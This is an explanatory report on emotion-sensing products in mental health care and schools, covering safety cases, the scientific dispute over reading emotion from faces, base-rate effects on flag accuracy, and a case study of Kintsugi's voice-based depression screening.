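# Emotion-sensing products in mental health care and education: the safety case and the evidence needed before deployment

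## Emotion-sensing products and what a safety case is

Affective computing is the design of systems that detect, interpret or respond to human emotion. Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at MIT, named the field in the 1990s, and for years most of the work was done in laboratories, with healthy volunteers and controlled recordings. Cheap sensors and machine learning have since turned it into commercial products. An emotion-sensing product infers a person's emotion, attention or mental state from signals such as the face, voice, gaze or writing. Buyers now include clinics and schools. Schlicher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally adaptive support*, reviewed affective computing for mental health and found early hints of benefit but little clinical validation.

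A clinic or school thinking of buying such a product needs to know what the product's score means, how often the score is wrong, and what happens to a patient or student when it is wrong. A safety case sets out the answers as one argument that an outsider can check.

### From signal to action

Most of these products first collect a signal, which can be video of a face, a voice recording, typed text, or readings from a wristband that tracks sweat through the skin's electrical conductance and the pulse through reflected light. Software then reduces the signal to features, which are numbers that describe it. For speech, engineers used to choose the features themselves, typically a compact summary of the energy at each frequency. Increasingly, a large network pretrained on speech produces them instead.

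A model trained on labeled examples then maps the features to a label. The label may be a category such as anger, a total on a depression questionnaire, or a position on a scale such as valence (how negative or positive the feeling is) or activation (how calm or excited the person is). The output is a score, often between 0 and 1, that a person or an automated system acts on.

Hume AI, which sells such measurements, illustrates its product with a caller who has been on hold for twenty minutes and scores 0.68 for frustration and 0.34 for tiredness. Its *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, written for an earlier product that the company withdrew in June 2026, explained that a score reflects how likely an average onlooker would be to describe the expression with that word, and that the scores are "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing". So 0.68 is a prediction of how onlookers would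 describe the caller's expression, though someone reading a dashboard in a hurry could easily mistake it for a 68% chance that the caller is frustrated.

A product's safety depends as much on the action its output leads to as on the model. A therapist might glance at a high distress score in a transcript a week later, or a member of staff might pull a pupil out of a lesson because of it. Everything up to the score may be identical in the two cases, but the possible harms are very different. The model's accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether the product is safe.

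### Where the labels come from

A model learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, so the source of those labels limits what the score can mean.

Acted recordings have the tidiest labels because each clip is labelled with the emotion the speaker was asked to perform. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, studied an Italian collection of 6,902 clips in which 431 speakers performed seven emotions, including "neutral", and five listeners judged each clip. Individual judgements matched the requested emotion 66.4% of the time. The most common answer among the five listeners matched it for 79.1% of clips, ranging from 67% for fear to 92% for neutral speech. The best model for predicting the requested emotion had an average recall of 0.825 across the seven categories, and the best model for predicting the listeners' most common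 answer reached 0.746. Giordano and colleagues decline to call the first model better because the two models predict different labels, and neither label records what the speakers felt while performing.

Outside raters are the usual alternative. *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) gives practical reasons for their popularity: hiring annotators is easier than collecting self-reports, several people can rate the same moment, and a rater judges from outward behaviour much as a model does. Commercial developers have used both actors and raters, and in both cases the labels describe expressions. According to Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding*, the developers of Emoreader trained it on 72,800 faces from 3,092 actors, while the company Affectiva used trained coders to mark images for the presence of disgust.

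People in recordings often rate their own emotions differently from outside raters. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured the gap with the concordance correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In a set of unscripted monologues whose speakers rated themselves immediately afterwards, agreement between speakers and raters was 0.30 for valence and about zero for activation. Models also agreed poorly with self-ratings. One voice model, trained on outsiders' ratings of podcasts, scored 0.48 against outsiders' ratings of activation in the monologues and 0.03 against the speakers' own. For valence, most models scored about 0.3 against self-ratings. Scores reached 0.8 on the monologues that mattered most to the speaker personally, but a language model had estimated which ones those were, so the result is worth following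 up but is not a sufficient basis for a product.

Emotions are no easier to read from text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States and asked them to mark which of 27 emotions, or "neutral", each of their posts expressed. Outside readers then labelled the same posts. On the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added emotions and has a maximum of 1, readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race averaged 0.32. Readers who differed on at least two of these averaged 0.28, and five language models from 2023 and 2024 averaged 0.40. Newer models may well score higher. The low human scores are the bigger problem, because human readers supply the labels in many training sets.

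Self-report also has weaknesses. People forget, or say what they think the listener wants to hear, and their answers depend on when they are asked. In another collection that El-Tawil and colleagues used, the speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and their agreement with outsiders rose to 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. That may be partly because the speakers were watching themselves as an outsider would.

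Schlicher and colleagues found that most clinical systems use a standard symptom scale as the label, such as the PHQ-9 for depression. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 27. It measures persistent symptoms, whereas an emotion label describes a moment. The PHQ-9 is also a screening tool and does not diagnose depression, so even a model that reproduced its totals perfectly would not provide a diagnosis.

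### Four things a product may claim to detect

Suppose a webcam records a pupil frowning and looking away from the screen. A developer could make four claims from that recording:

- She is frowning and her gaze has left the screen. This is a visible expression, and anyone can check it against the video.
- She feels frustrated. This is a felt emotion, and the best available witness is the pupil.
- She has stopped attending, or is in distress. This is a state, which a developer might check against her later recall of the lesson or a trained observer's judgement.
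- She has an attention disorder or depression. This is a clinical condition, and the check is a clinician's assessment, ideally a structured interview.

Each claim needs its own reference standard, the best available judgement of the true state, to test the product against. Good results on one claim do not carry over to another. A product can detect frowns almost perfectly but have no construct validity for frustration, meaning that it does not measure frustration as it claims to. Psychologists dispute whether feelings can be soundly inferred from facial expressions at all.

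The law makes some of the same distinctions. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that the European Union's AI Act does not count merely detecting a smile or a raised voice as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The Act also leaves out physical states such as pain and fatigue. The think tank calls the line between physical states and emotions thin, since a tired face and a sad one can look alike.

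Developers can also make different claims about the same product in their marketing. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's regulator for medicines and medical devices, judges a product by its intended use, which is the purpose, users and setting that the developer states for it. MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* gives the example of an app whose website promises better well-being while its social media posts suggest that it lowers the risk of depression. The developer must either comply with medical device regulations or remove the suggestion about depression.

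Products also differ in whether they act on what they measure. The MHRA's examples include software that monitors how a person uses a phone and raises an alarm when the pattern suggests a relapse. This software only measures, so a wrong score does harm mainly through people who act on it or who become less watchful because no alarm came. Another example is an AI therapist that replies to the user and suggests exercises. A third is a closed-loop product that uses sleep, heart rate and the user's answers to recommend an intervention. These last two can act on a mistaken reading before any professional has seen it. Their developers need evidence that the response helps people, as well as evidence that the reading is right. All three products are likely to count as medical devices in Britain if they have a medical purpose, even the one that only measures.

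### How often a flag is right

Many products turn the score into a flag by setting a threshold. Four quantities describe how such a flag performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the product flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the condition. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it follows from the other three:

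PPV = (sens × prev) / (sens × prev + (1 − spec) × (1 − prev))

The top line counts the correct flags. The bottom line counts all flags, correct and false.

People regularly mistake a test's sensitivity, the share of people with a condition who test positive, for its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with positive results who have the condition. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* opens with a blood test that comes back positive for about 86% of men who have prostate cancer. The chance that a man with a positive result has cancer also depends on how many healthy men test positive, so a positive result does not make cancer almost certain.

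The effect of prevalence is large. Take an invented product with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and let 1,000 people use it in each of three places:

| Setting | Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist clinic | 40% | 320 | 60 | 84% |
| General practice | 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Whole school | 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

In the school, staff would follow up about thirteen pupils for each one who has the condition. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the PPV there only to 9%, while raising specificity to 99% instead would increase it to 45%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that sensitivity and specificity are broadly stable properties of a test, while predictive values change with prevalence. All of these figures can also change with the mix of people tested. Testing a product in a clinic therefore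 does not show how it will perform in a school.

Real predictions also have a low PPV when the outcome is rare. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found specificities of 91% to 95%, but the PPV was only 6% to 17% at the prevalence in the studies. For low-prevalence populations, the estimated PPV fell to 0.1%, or one correct flag in a thousand. The algorithms were not emotion-sensing products, but any product that looks for rare crises in a large population faces the same problem.

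All of this assumes that someone can determine who has the condition. A structured interview comes close to doing that for depression, but there may be no agreed standard for "frustrated" or "disengaged". Without one, a sensitivity of 80% means only that the product flags 80% of the cases that are positive under the developer's chosen labels.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This wording comes from a British defence standard, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) still follows. The method is older than the standard, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the British nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore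 oil and rail industries followed after their own disasters. Regulators had concluded that detailed rules would lag behind fast-changing technology, so they set goals and left developers and operators to work out how to meet them and to argue that they had.

The parts are few. A top claim states that the product is acceptably safe. The context fixes the product, its users and the setting. Sub-claims break the top claim into pieces small enough to test, usually one or more for each hazard, a hazard being a situation, caused or worsened by the product, that could lead to harm. Evidence supports each sub-claim, and assumptions record what the argument relies on without having proved it. Here is a miniature for an imaginary wristband:

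- Top claim and context: the wristband is acceptably safe for alerting nurses to distress in adult inpatients on a staffed psychiatric ward.
- Sub-claim and evidence: missed alerts do not leave patients worse off, because nurses still make their usual rounds; incident records from a three-month trial show no rise in harm.
- Assumption: nurses will keep making those rounds once they have grown used to the wristband.

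This case would most likely fail at the third line. Nurses who trust a device may check less often, and then the trial's results no longer apply to the ward. Writing the assumption down lets the hospital monitor whether it still holds.

The "because" in the second line also matters. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise some recent safety cases for advanced AI models for attaching evidence to a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. They also insist that work on a safety case should start during design and continue until the system is withdrawn. If a developer writes the safety case only after testing, it comes too late to change the design.

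Safety cases can become mere paperwork, as the official review showed after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that there is little robust evidence that they make industries safer, and that people adopt them largely because they seem sensible. That is a fair reason to judge a safety case only by the evidence in it.

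### Patients and students

What counts as acceptable depends on the people named in the context line. Patients in mental health care are often unwell when they are measured, and an error can harm them more. A false "all clear" for a suicidal patient is more serious than a misread mood in a market research panel. Many students are minors. When developers test whether users understand a tool, the MHRA tells them to consider whether those users may be children, be neurodivergent or have impaired mental capacity, and to test with people who represent them. Training data makes these differences between people more important. Schlicher and colleagues cite studies in which depression detectors performed differently for men and women, and in which models trained on one culture did worse in another.

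Patients and pupils cannot easily refuse these products. A patient may fear that refusing will affect her treatment, and a pupil who must attend school and do homework on the school's laptop has no practical way to refuse the software on it. The Future of Privacy Forum identifies this imbalance of power as the main reason for the special European rules on emotion inference in schools and workplaces. The imbalance also weakens a defence available to developers of consumer apps, that anyone who dislikes the product can stop using it. In a clinic or a classroom, a signed consent form is weak evidence that someone is using the product by choice. A safety case that relies on people opting out must therefore include evidence that they can.

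## The dispute over reading emotion from faces

A camera can show that a pupil frowned, but a product can reliably report that she felt sad only if frowning is a dependable sign of sadness. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether it is. Developers who advertise software that "detects emotion" are assuming that such links are dependable, often without realizing that this is disputed.

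### Basic emotions

Much of the commercial software is based on the work of the American psychologist Paul Ekman. His basic emotion theory is that a small set of emotions evolved, each with its own physiology, function and facial signal. According to van Heijst and colleagues (2023), theorists agree on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. Surprise is usually included as a sixth.

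Ekman and Wallace Friesen also published the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each visible facial movement a number. Unit 4 lowers the brow, and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. The scowl that the theory predicts for anger combines the units for a lowered brow, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips. The system describes only movement, so software can detect the units without relying on the theory. It relies on the theory when it looks up the matching emotion in a table.

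Most of the evidence for the theory came from studies of how people judge faces. Experimenters show participants photographs of posed expressions and ask them to choose the best match from a short list of emotion words. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University and a prominent critic of the theory, acknowledges on her website that Westerners pick the expected word about 85% of the time.

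Ekman also worked with the Fore, a remote people of Papua New Guinea. He read them short stories and asked them to show how the person in each story would look. American students then watched recordings of nine Fore participants and chose among six emotion words. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that the students picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust. For surprise and fear they did no better than chance. Any rival theory has to explain why two groups with very little in common agreed on the other four expressions more often than chance.

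The theory has since become less strict. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. Besides the face, they look for signals in the voice, gaze, touch and movements of the head and body, and in how all of these change over time. Angry people who do not scowl are not strong evidence against this version of the theory, but they are a serious problem for a product that only matches webcam images to six facial expressions.

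### What the 2019 review tested

Barrett and her four co-authors were not sure they would agree. They spent two years reviewing more than 1,000 studies. Their review examined what they call the common view, that anyone can read a person's emotion from the face, rather than Ekman's theory as such.

Barrett and colleagues set four tests. Reliability means that people who feel an emotion usually make the predicted face. Specificity means that they seldom make that face otherwise. Generalisability means that both results hold across studies, settings and cultures. Validity means that the person really is in the emotional state in question. For the first two tests they borrowed cut-offs from earlier researchers: a rate of 70% to 90% is strong evidence, 40% to 69% moderate and 20% to 39% weak. Their verdicts include these:

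| Evidence | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' spontaneous expressions, in laboratories and in daily life | Weak | Unknown |
| Adults' posed expressions | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Expressions of infants and toddlers | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Viewers matching faces to a list of words | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Viewers describing faces in their own words | Weak to moderate | Weak |

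The adults in these studies lived in industrialised countries. The conclusions about viewers show how much the results of the classic experiment depend on its list of words. A viewer who must choose from six emotions cannot answer that a scowling man looks puzzled or has a stomach ache. When given a suitable story, viewers readily call a scowling face "determined" and a gasping face "pained".

For spontaneous expressions, the review relied on an early version of a meta-analysis covering 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, and the rate ranged from 11% to 35% across the six emotions.

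A more famous figure, that people scowl about 30% of the time when they are angry, comes from an interview Barrett gave to The Verge, which the Association for Psychological Science excerpted. She said "less than 30 percent of the time". A later essay, Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, gives about 35% for people in urban cultures, including partial scowls. Both figures are consistent with weak reliability, but the rate varies with who gets angry, what they are angry at, and how much of a scowl the coders require.

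The figure is also often reversed. *What's Not Written on Your Face*, an item in an AI newsletter, stated that a scowl indicates anger only 30% of the time. That describes positive predictive value (how often a scowling person is angry), whereas Barrett was talking about sensitivity (how often an angry person scowls). Even the review has a diagram that wrongly defines positive predictive value as the probability that someone who is angry is scowling.

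How reliably a scowl indicates anger depends on how often people scowl when they are not angry. Suppose a woman is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments in her week and scowls in 30 of those 100. If she also scowls in 10% of the other 900 moments, because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes, that adds 90 scowls, and a scowl means anger 25% of the time. If she scowls in only 1% of them, a scowl means anger 77% of the time. In both cases, she scowls in 30% of her angry moments. A product's users need to know the rate of scowling without anger, but most studies do not report it, which is why the specificity column has so many unknowns.

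Validity is even harder to establish. No measurement of heart rate, sweat or brain activity reliably distinguishes one emotion from another, so researchers rely on what participants report, what observers think or what the experimenter assumes a film clip will make people feel. Barrett and colleagues therefore argue that most published accuracy figures actually measure agreement between people. Without concluding that faces are meaningless, they object that a scowl means different things in different situations and that software analyzing only the face ignores the situation.

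### One set of numbers, two conclusions

Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols published the finished meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), two years later. It analyzed the review's evidence more fully, so it does not count as independent confirmation. The average co-occurrence between an emotion and its complete predicted expression was 0.13, or about one episode in eight. Counting partial expressions raised the average to 0.23. The correlation between the intensity of the feeling and the intensity of the expression averaged 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

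Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They estimated that the association is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than about three-quarters of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality research. They also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols's main analyses of happiness excluded studies of "amusement" and studies that tracked the same person across different feelings. They expected the effects to be larger with these studies included.

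Witkower and colleagues have a good case on the scientific question. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable in psychology, and a theory that predicts which muscles will move has some merit. But a clinic must judge one patient at a time. If feeling and expression both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.30, someone who uses the expression to guess whether a person feels more or less than the average will be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Larger effects from better-chosen studies would raise that figure, but they would have to be much larger before a counsellor could act on a single reading.

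Opinion has changed little since then. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a 2025 review that urges researchers to use spontaneous expressions, reports general agreement that certain expressions accompany certain emotions more often than expected by chance, but calls the relationship weak and variable.

### Six million videos

Laboratory studies are limited because a short film clip shown to a student in a booth may not produce much emotion or much reason to show it. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) instead examined 6 million public videos from 144 countries. It is the best large-scale evidence that expressions follow a common pattern around the world.

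Cowen and Prasad (2021) explain the method in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*. Annotators watched clips and marked which of 28 kinds of expression they saw. The researchers gave them no training, definitions or examples, because they wanted an ordinary person's impression. They then trained a neural network to reproduce those impressions from the moving face, and kept the 16 expressions it reproduced best. They used other networks to identify what each video was about, such as a wedding or a sporting event, and calculated which expressions were associated with which contexts in each of 12 world regions.

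A network that processes the whole picture might label a scene a party because people in it are smiling, which would make the result circular. So the team analysed 3 million videos with a network that used both pictures and text, and another 3 million with one that used only titles and descriptions. The pattern held in both analyses. Expressions that people associate with awe appeared in videos of fireworks, and those associated with triumph appeared at sporting events. About 70% of the associations between expression and context were common to the regions, and neighbouring regions resembled each other more than distant ones. Yasmin Anwar reported for UC Berkeley that Keltner said the result supports Darwin's theory that emotional expression is universal.

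Nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. The 70% is a measure of how similar regions are to one another, not the share of emotions that the software gets right. The annotators were also a narrow group. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* notes that they were all English speakers in India. Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the paper, told the magazine that studying expressions in context was "absolutely a step forward" but that using such information to judge people would be premature.

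A rival explanation for the pattern is that people may smile at weddings because weddings call for smiling. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of winning judo fighters. In both, the supposedly genuine smile, which creases the corners of the eyes, depended more on whether the athletes were interacting with an audience than on how happy they reported being. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled that way in one study and 25 of 119 in the other.

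A later experiment, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, compared 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to evocative material with their own reports of what they had felt. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of reported experience, despite very large differences between individuals. This is better evidence for emotion sensing than the six million videos because it compares faces with people's own accounts, and it suggests that faces carry more than the six classic emotions. However, a system could detect 12 dimensions across tens of thousands of recordings and still be wrong about any one viewer quite often. The results also may not apply to patients in distress, because the participants were volunteers watching clips.

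### Errors across groups

A product can perform well on average and still fail for one group. In an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2021), the AI scholar Kate Crawford wrote that researchers had shown that facial software rates Black faces as having more negative emotions than white faces. In a school, such a bias could lead staff to question some pupils about anger they do not feel.

Google's check on its own model illustrates how hard it is to rule out bias learned from raters. Cowen and Prasad report that the model performed consistently across the demographic groups in a separate set of labelled images, which they take as support for the view that it is "not measurably biased". But the labels in that set were similar to those used to train the model. If raters tend to see anger in one group's neutral faces, a model that has learned the same tendency will score well on every group. To test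 whether a model reads felt emotion fairly, researchers need the people in the pictures to report what they felt.

Culture affects both how people read facial expressions and how they produce them. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. Barrett and colleagues recount that when participants heard a story and chose between faces, they did better than chance only when one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant. When participants used their own words, 65% called a scowling face angry, but they often called frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces angry too. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read a wide-eyed gasp as a threat, whereas Ekman's theory assigns it to fear. Differences in producing expressions also appear in less remote societies. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in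 Japanese Laypeople*, participants who worked from photographs made all the target expressions clearly, but those who worked from scenarios clearly made only happiness and surprise.

Age matters just as much for a product meant for schools. Researchers who filmed families at home for four days found that children who were quarrelling or in trouble over homework raised their voices 42% of the time but scowled only 16% of the time. Babies' faces hardly match the predictions at all. When experimenters held one-year-olds by the arm to make them angry, 24% of the infants made the movements predicted for anger, and 54% made those predicted for surprise.

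Good results across race, sex and age do not show that a product works for autistic people or people with psychiatric illness. Autistic people may express feelings in ways that strangers misread. Depression, schizophrenia and some antipsychotic drugs can reduce facial movement, so a product trained on healthy volunteers may classify a flat face as calm in the patients whose distress a clinic most wants to notice. Google's post reports no test by diagnosis. A developer who intends to sell to psychiatric wards has to test on psychiatric patients, with enough people in each diagnosis and on each common medication to reveal a difference.

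### What a higher benchmark score would mean

AI models have improved greatly since 2019, and those that take in video, sound and text together have access to some of the context that Barrett and colleagues found missing. Developers can reasonably expect these models to outperform older systems. In a 2017 contest to detect facial movements in everyday images, 38 systems scored below 83% for accuracy and below 0.65 on F1, but those scores would be a poor guide to current software.

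Whether a higher score means better access to feelings depends on who labeled the test data. In El-Tawil and colleagues' tests, the voice model that tracked outside raters barely agreed with the speakers themselves. The same gap can occur with faces when outsiders supply the labels.

Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, make clear that they modelled the meanings people attribute to faces. The team, which included researchers from Hume AI, had 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions from photographs and rate what each one conveyed. Using a neural network, they found 28 dimensions in those meanings. That is a much richer vocabulary than six emotions, and a product built on it could describe well how a face strikes people, but it would still model only those impressions.

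Better modelling of raters does not fix the matter. Suppose that raters' judgements correlate at ρ = 0.3 with what people feel, and that an excellent new model correlates at r = 0.9 with the raters. The model's correlation with feeling can then lie anywhere in this range:

rρ ± √((1 − r²)(1 − ρ²))

With these numbers, the range runs from about −0.15 to 0.69. The model might be picking up real signs of feeling that the raters missed, or it might be worse than the raters. Finding out which requires a comparison with the people themselves, because the benchmark score is consistent with both.

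Raters are also less consistent than a fixed answer key implies. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults and children sorted faces, ranging from neutral to scowling, as "calm" or "upset". Those who saw more scowls began to need a stronger scowl to call a face upset. Someone who labels complaint calls all morning may well shift their threshold in the same way. Hiring actors to portray emotions also has problems. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions, and only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. Viewers also judged the actors differently once they had read the scenario.

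### Claims a developer can defend

In 2018 Microsoft's website said its face software recognised emotions that are "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In 2022 the company withdrew emotion inference from its face service. NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy?* mentions Microsoft's commitment to remove the feature and describes vendors proposing voice analysis for loan decisions, recruitment and mental health screening. Voice analysis has the same problem of establishing what a person actually felt, which is needed to judge whether the system is right. Lawmakers in the European Union have since cited the weak science among their reasons for restricting emotion inference in schools.

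A developer can still defend a claim that software detects a frown if tests matched the lighting, camera angles and population of the setting where it will run. A developer can also defend a claim that onlookers would call the expression sad if the people who rated the expressions resemble those onlookers. Predicting onlookers' judgments might be useful for training actors or teachers, who want to know how they come across.

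A claim that the person feels sad needs much more evidence. The developer would have to collect reports of feelings from people like the intended users, in the intended setting and close to the time of measurement, and publish how often the product indicates sadness when they are not sad. Present evidence does not support such a claim about an individual from the face alone. Barrett and colleagues leave open a more promising approach, which combines many measurements with information about the situation and learns each person's own patterns. The developer would have to show that such a product is accurate for each person, and could not assume that it will work on a new patient's first day.

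A model could predict a clinical outcome well from facial movement even if basic emotion theory were entirely wrong. If it predicts which patients will relapse within six weeks, for example, researchers can check its predictions against the relapses that occur without settling whether a still face reflects sadness, exhaustion or the side effects of a drug. The same is true of software that screens for depression from the voice, if its developer tests it against structured interviews.

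Without a theory of why the prediction works, developers cannot tell when it will stop working. If the relapse model is detecting the stiffness that one drug causes, its performance may collapse in a hospital that prescribes a different drug. The developer therefore has to test the model again in the new hospital, and after any large change in treatment at the old one.

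## Kintsugi: screening for depression from the voice

People in a depressive episode often speak more slowly than usual, with longer and more frequent pauses. Kintsugi, a startup in Berkeley, California, spent seven years trying to build a screening test based on these changes. Its software scored the sound of a person's speech and ignored the words. "It's not what somebody says, it's how they're saying it," said the founder, Grace Chang, in Axios' *New AI tools are helping doctors screen for mental health conditions* (2023).

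Kintsugi presented the product in November 2025 at a hearing of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Its slides, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, show the software running in the background of a telehealth visit or a call with a care manager. The software analyses 20 seconds of sound and prompts the clinician to ask further questions. Kintsugi described it as "invisible to the patient" and presented this as a selling point, but a patient calling about a knee problem might not see it as an advantage.

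Chang's main target was primary care. She told the committee that American clinics screen for depression in only about 4% of primary care visits (transcript of FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2025). She said this was partly because the paper questionnaire is hard to fit into a visit of 15 to 17 minutes.

### The published study

The main evidence is *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025), published in the Annals of Family Medicine. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held equity in it. The researchers recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them $5 each. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, and answered "How was your day?" aloud for at least 25 seconds. Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 14,898 met the criteria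 and supplied usable recordings. The researchers counted a score of 10 or more as a sign of moderate to severe depression.

The software reached a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%, but these figures cover only 3,536 of the 14,898 people. The team used 10,442 people to train the model and tested it on the other 4,456. The figures exclude 920 people in the test group whose scores fell into a middle band, for whom the software recommended further evaluation without giving a result.

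A middle band is sensible in a screening product, because a clinician can give those patients the questionnaire. It also makes the accuracy figures look better, since they leave out the hardest cases. Just over 45% of the whole sample scored above the cut-off. If the same was true of the 920, the software flagged only about 57% of all those above the cut-off.

Some of the people the software missed were not borderline cases. Mazur and colleagues report in their supplement that the people it wrongly cleared had an average PHQ-9 score of 14.2. Those it wrongly flagged averaged 6.1, so many of them had some symptoms. The median recording contained 58 seconds of speech, so the study is weak support for a product that needs only 20.

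### What a flag would mean in a clinic

In the study, 69% of flags were correct. That figure depends on the unusually high share of participants above the cut-off, as Mazur and colleagues acknowledge. The formula for positive predictive value gives a much lower figure for an ordinary clinic. The table applies the study's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients who receive a verdict:

| Share scoring 10 or more on the PHQ-9 | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | PPV |
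|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 | 239 | 29 | 23% |
| 30% | 214 | 186 | 86 | 54% |

A general practice is probably closer to the first row. A clinic that used the software only on patients it already had reason to worry about might be closer to the second.

At 10% prevalence, the clinic has to follow up 310 patients to find 71 with depression. If a fifth of patients fall in the middle band and get no verdict, as in the study, the clinic must run the software on about 1,260 people to get 1,000 verdicts, and the other 260 need the questionnaire. In total, 570 patients, or 45% of those screened, still need a questionnaire or a conversation.

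On these figures, the software can only do worse than giving every patient the PHQ-9, because its results are scored against the PHQ-9. Its advantage is convenience. Chang preferred to compare it with what clinics actually do. A clinic that screens 4% of its patients at random finds about 4 of every 100 people above the cut-off, while the software would flag 71 of them. That is a serious argument for the software, but a clinic with no time for nine questions would have to find time for several hundred follow-ups, and the flags only help patients if someone follows them up.

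Chang told the FDA's committee that even if 35% of patients got no result, the software would still increase usable screening 15-fold. That calculation compares the 65% of patients who would get a result with the 4% whom clinics screen now, and it counts wrong results as gains too.

The 29 missed patients are the more worrying group. Mazur and colleagues considered the risk from missed cases minimal because the software was meant to supplement existing screening. This assumes clinicians will keep asking about mood after the software reports "Signs of Depression Not Detected", and a clinic would have to check that they do.

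### From questionnaire to interview

The PHQ-9 is an imperfect test for depression. Mazur and colleagues give its sensitivity and specificity as 88% each. If 100 of 1,000 patients had depression, it would correctly flag 88 of them and wrongly flag 108 others. A voice model that reproduced the questionnaire's results perfectly would wrongly flag the same 108 patients, and fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

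The voice model and the questionnaire can also agree because of a physical illness rather than depression. The questionnaire covers tiredness, sleep and appetite, all of which physical illness can affect. A patient with severe anaemia may score above 10 and also sound flat and slow, so the model's result matches the questionnaire label although neither has detected depression.

A clinician can sort out such a case by asking what else is going on. In the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5, or SCID-5, the interviewer works systematically through the criteria in the American diagnostic manual, asks follow-up questions, and then decides whether the patient meets the criteria for a diagnosis. The interview still relies on what patients say about themselves. Chang said that each interview in Kintsugi's study took an hour and a half to two hours.

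Kintsugi registered at least three studies that used the interview. The first enrolled 132 people in California and has finished, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Study*. The second, recorded in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study*, was a pilot with up to 500 people, about half of them depressed. The last was the pivotal study, meant to support an application to the FDA. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* describes a plan to compare the software's output with a clinician's SCID-5 diagnosis in up to 1,000 adults. Chang described the study as prospective and double-blind. Blinding matters because an interviewer who knows the software's result may lean towards it.

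The pivotal study began on 27 March 2025, and WhichTrial's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* gives October 2025 as the expected end. The registry record still lists the study as enrolling. Kintsugi appears to have closed without publishing the results, so nobody outside the company can say how well the software agreed with the interview.

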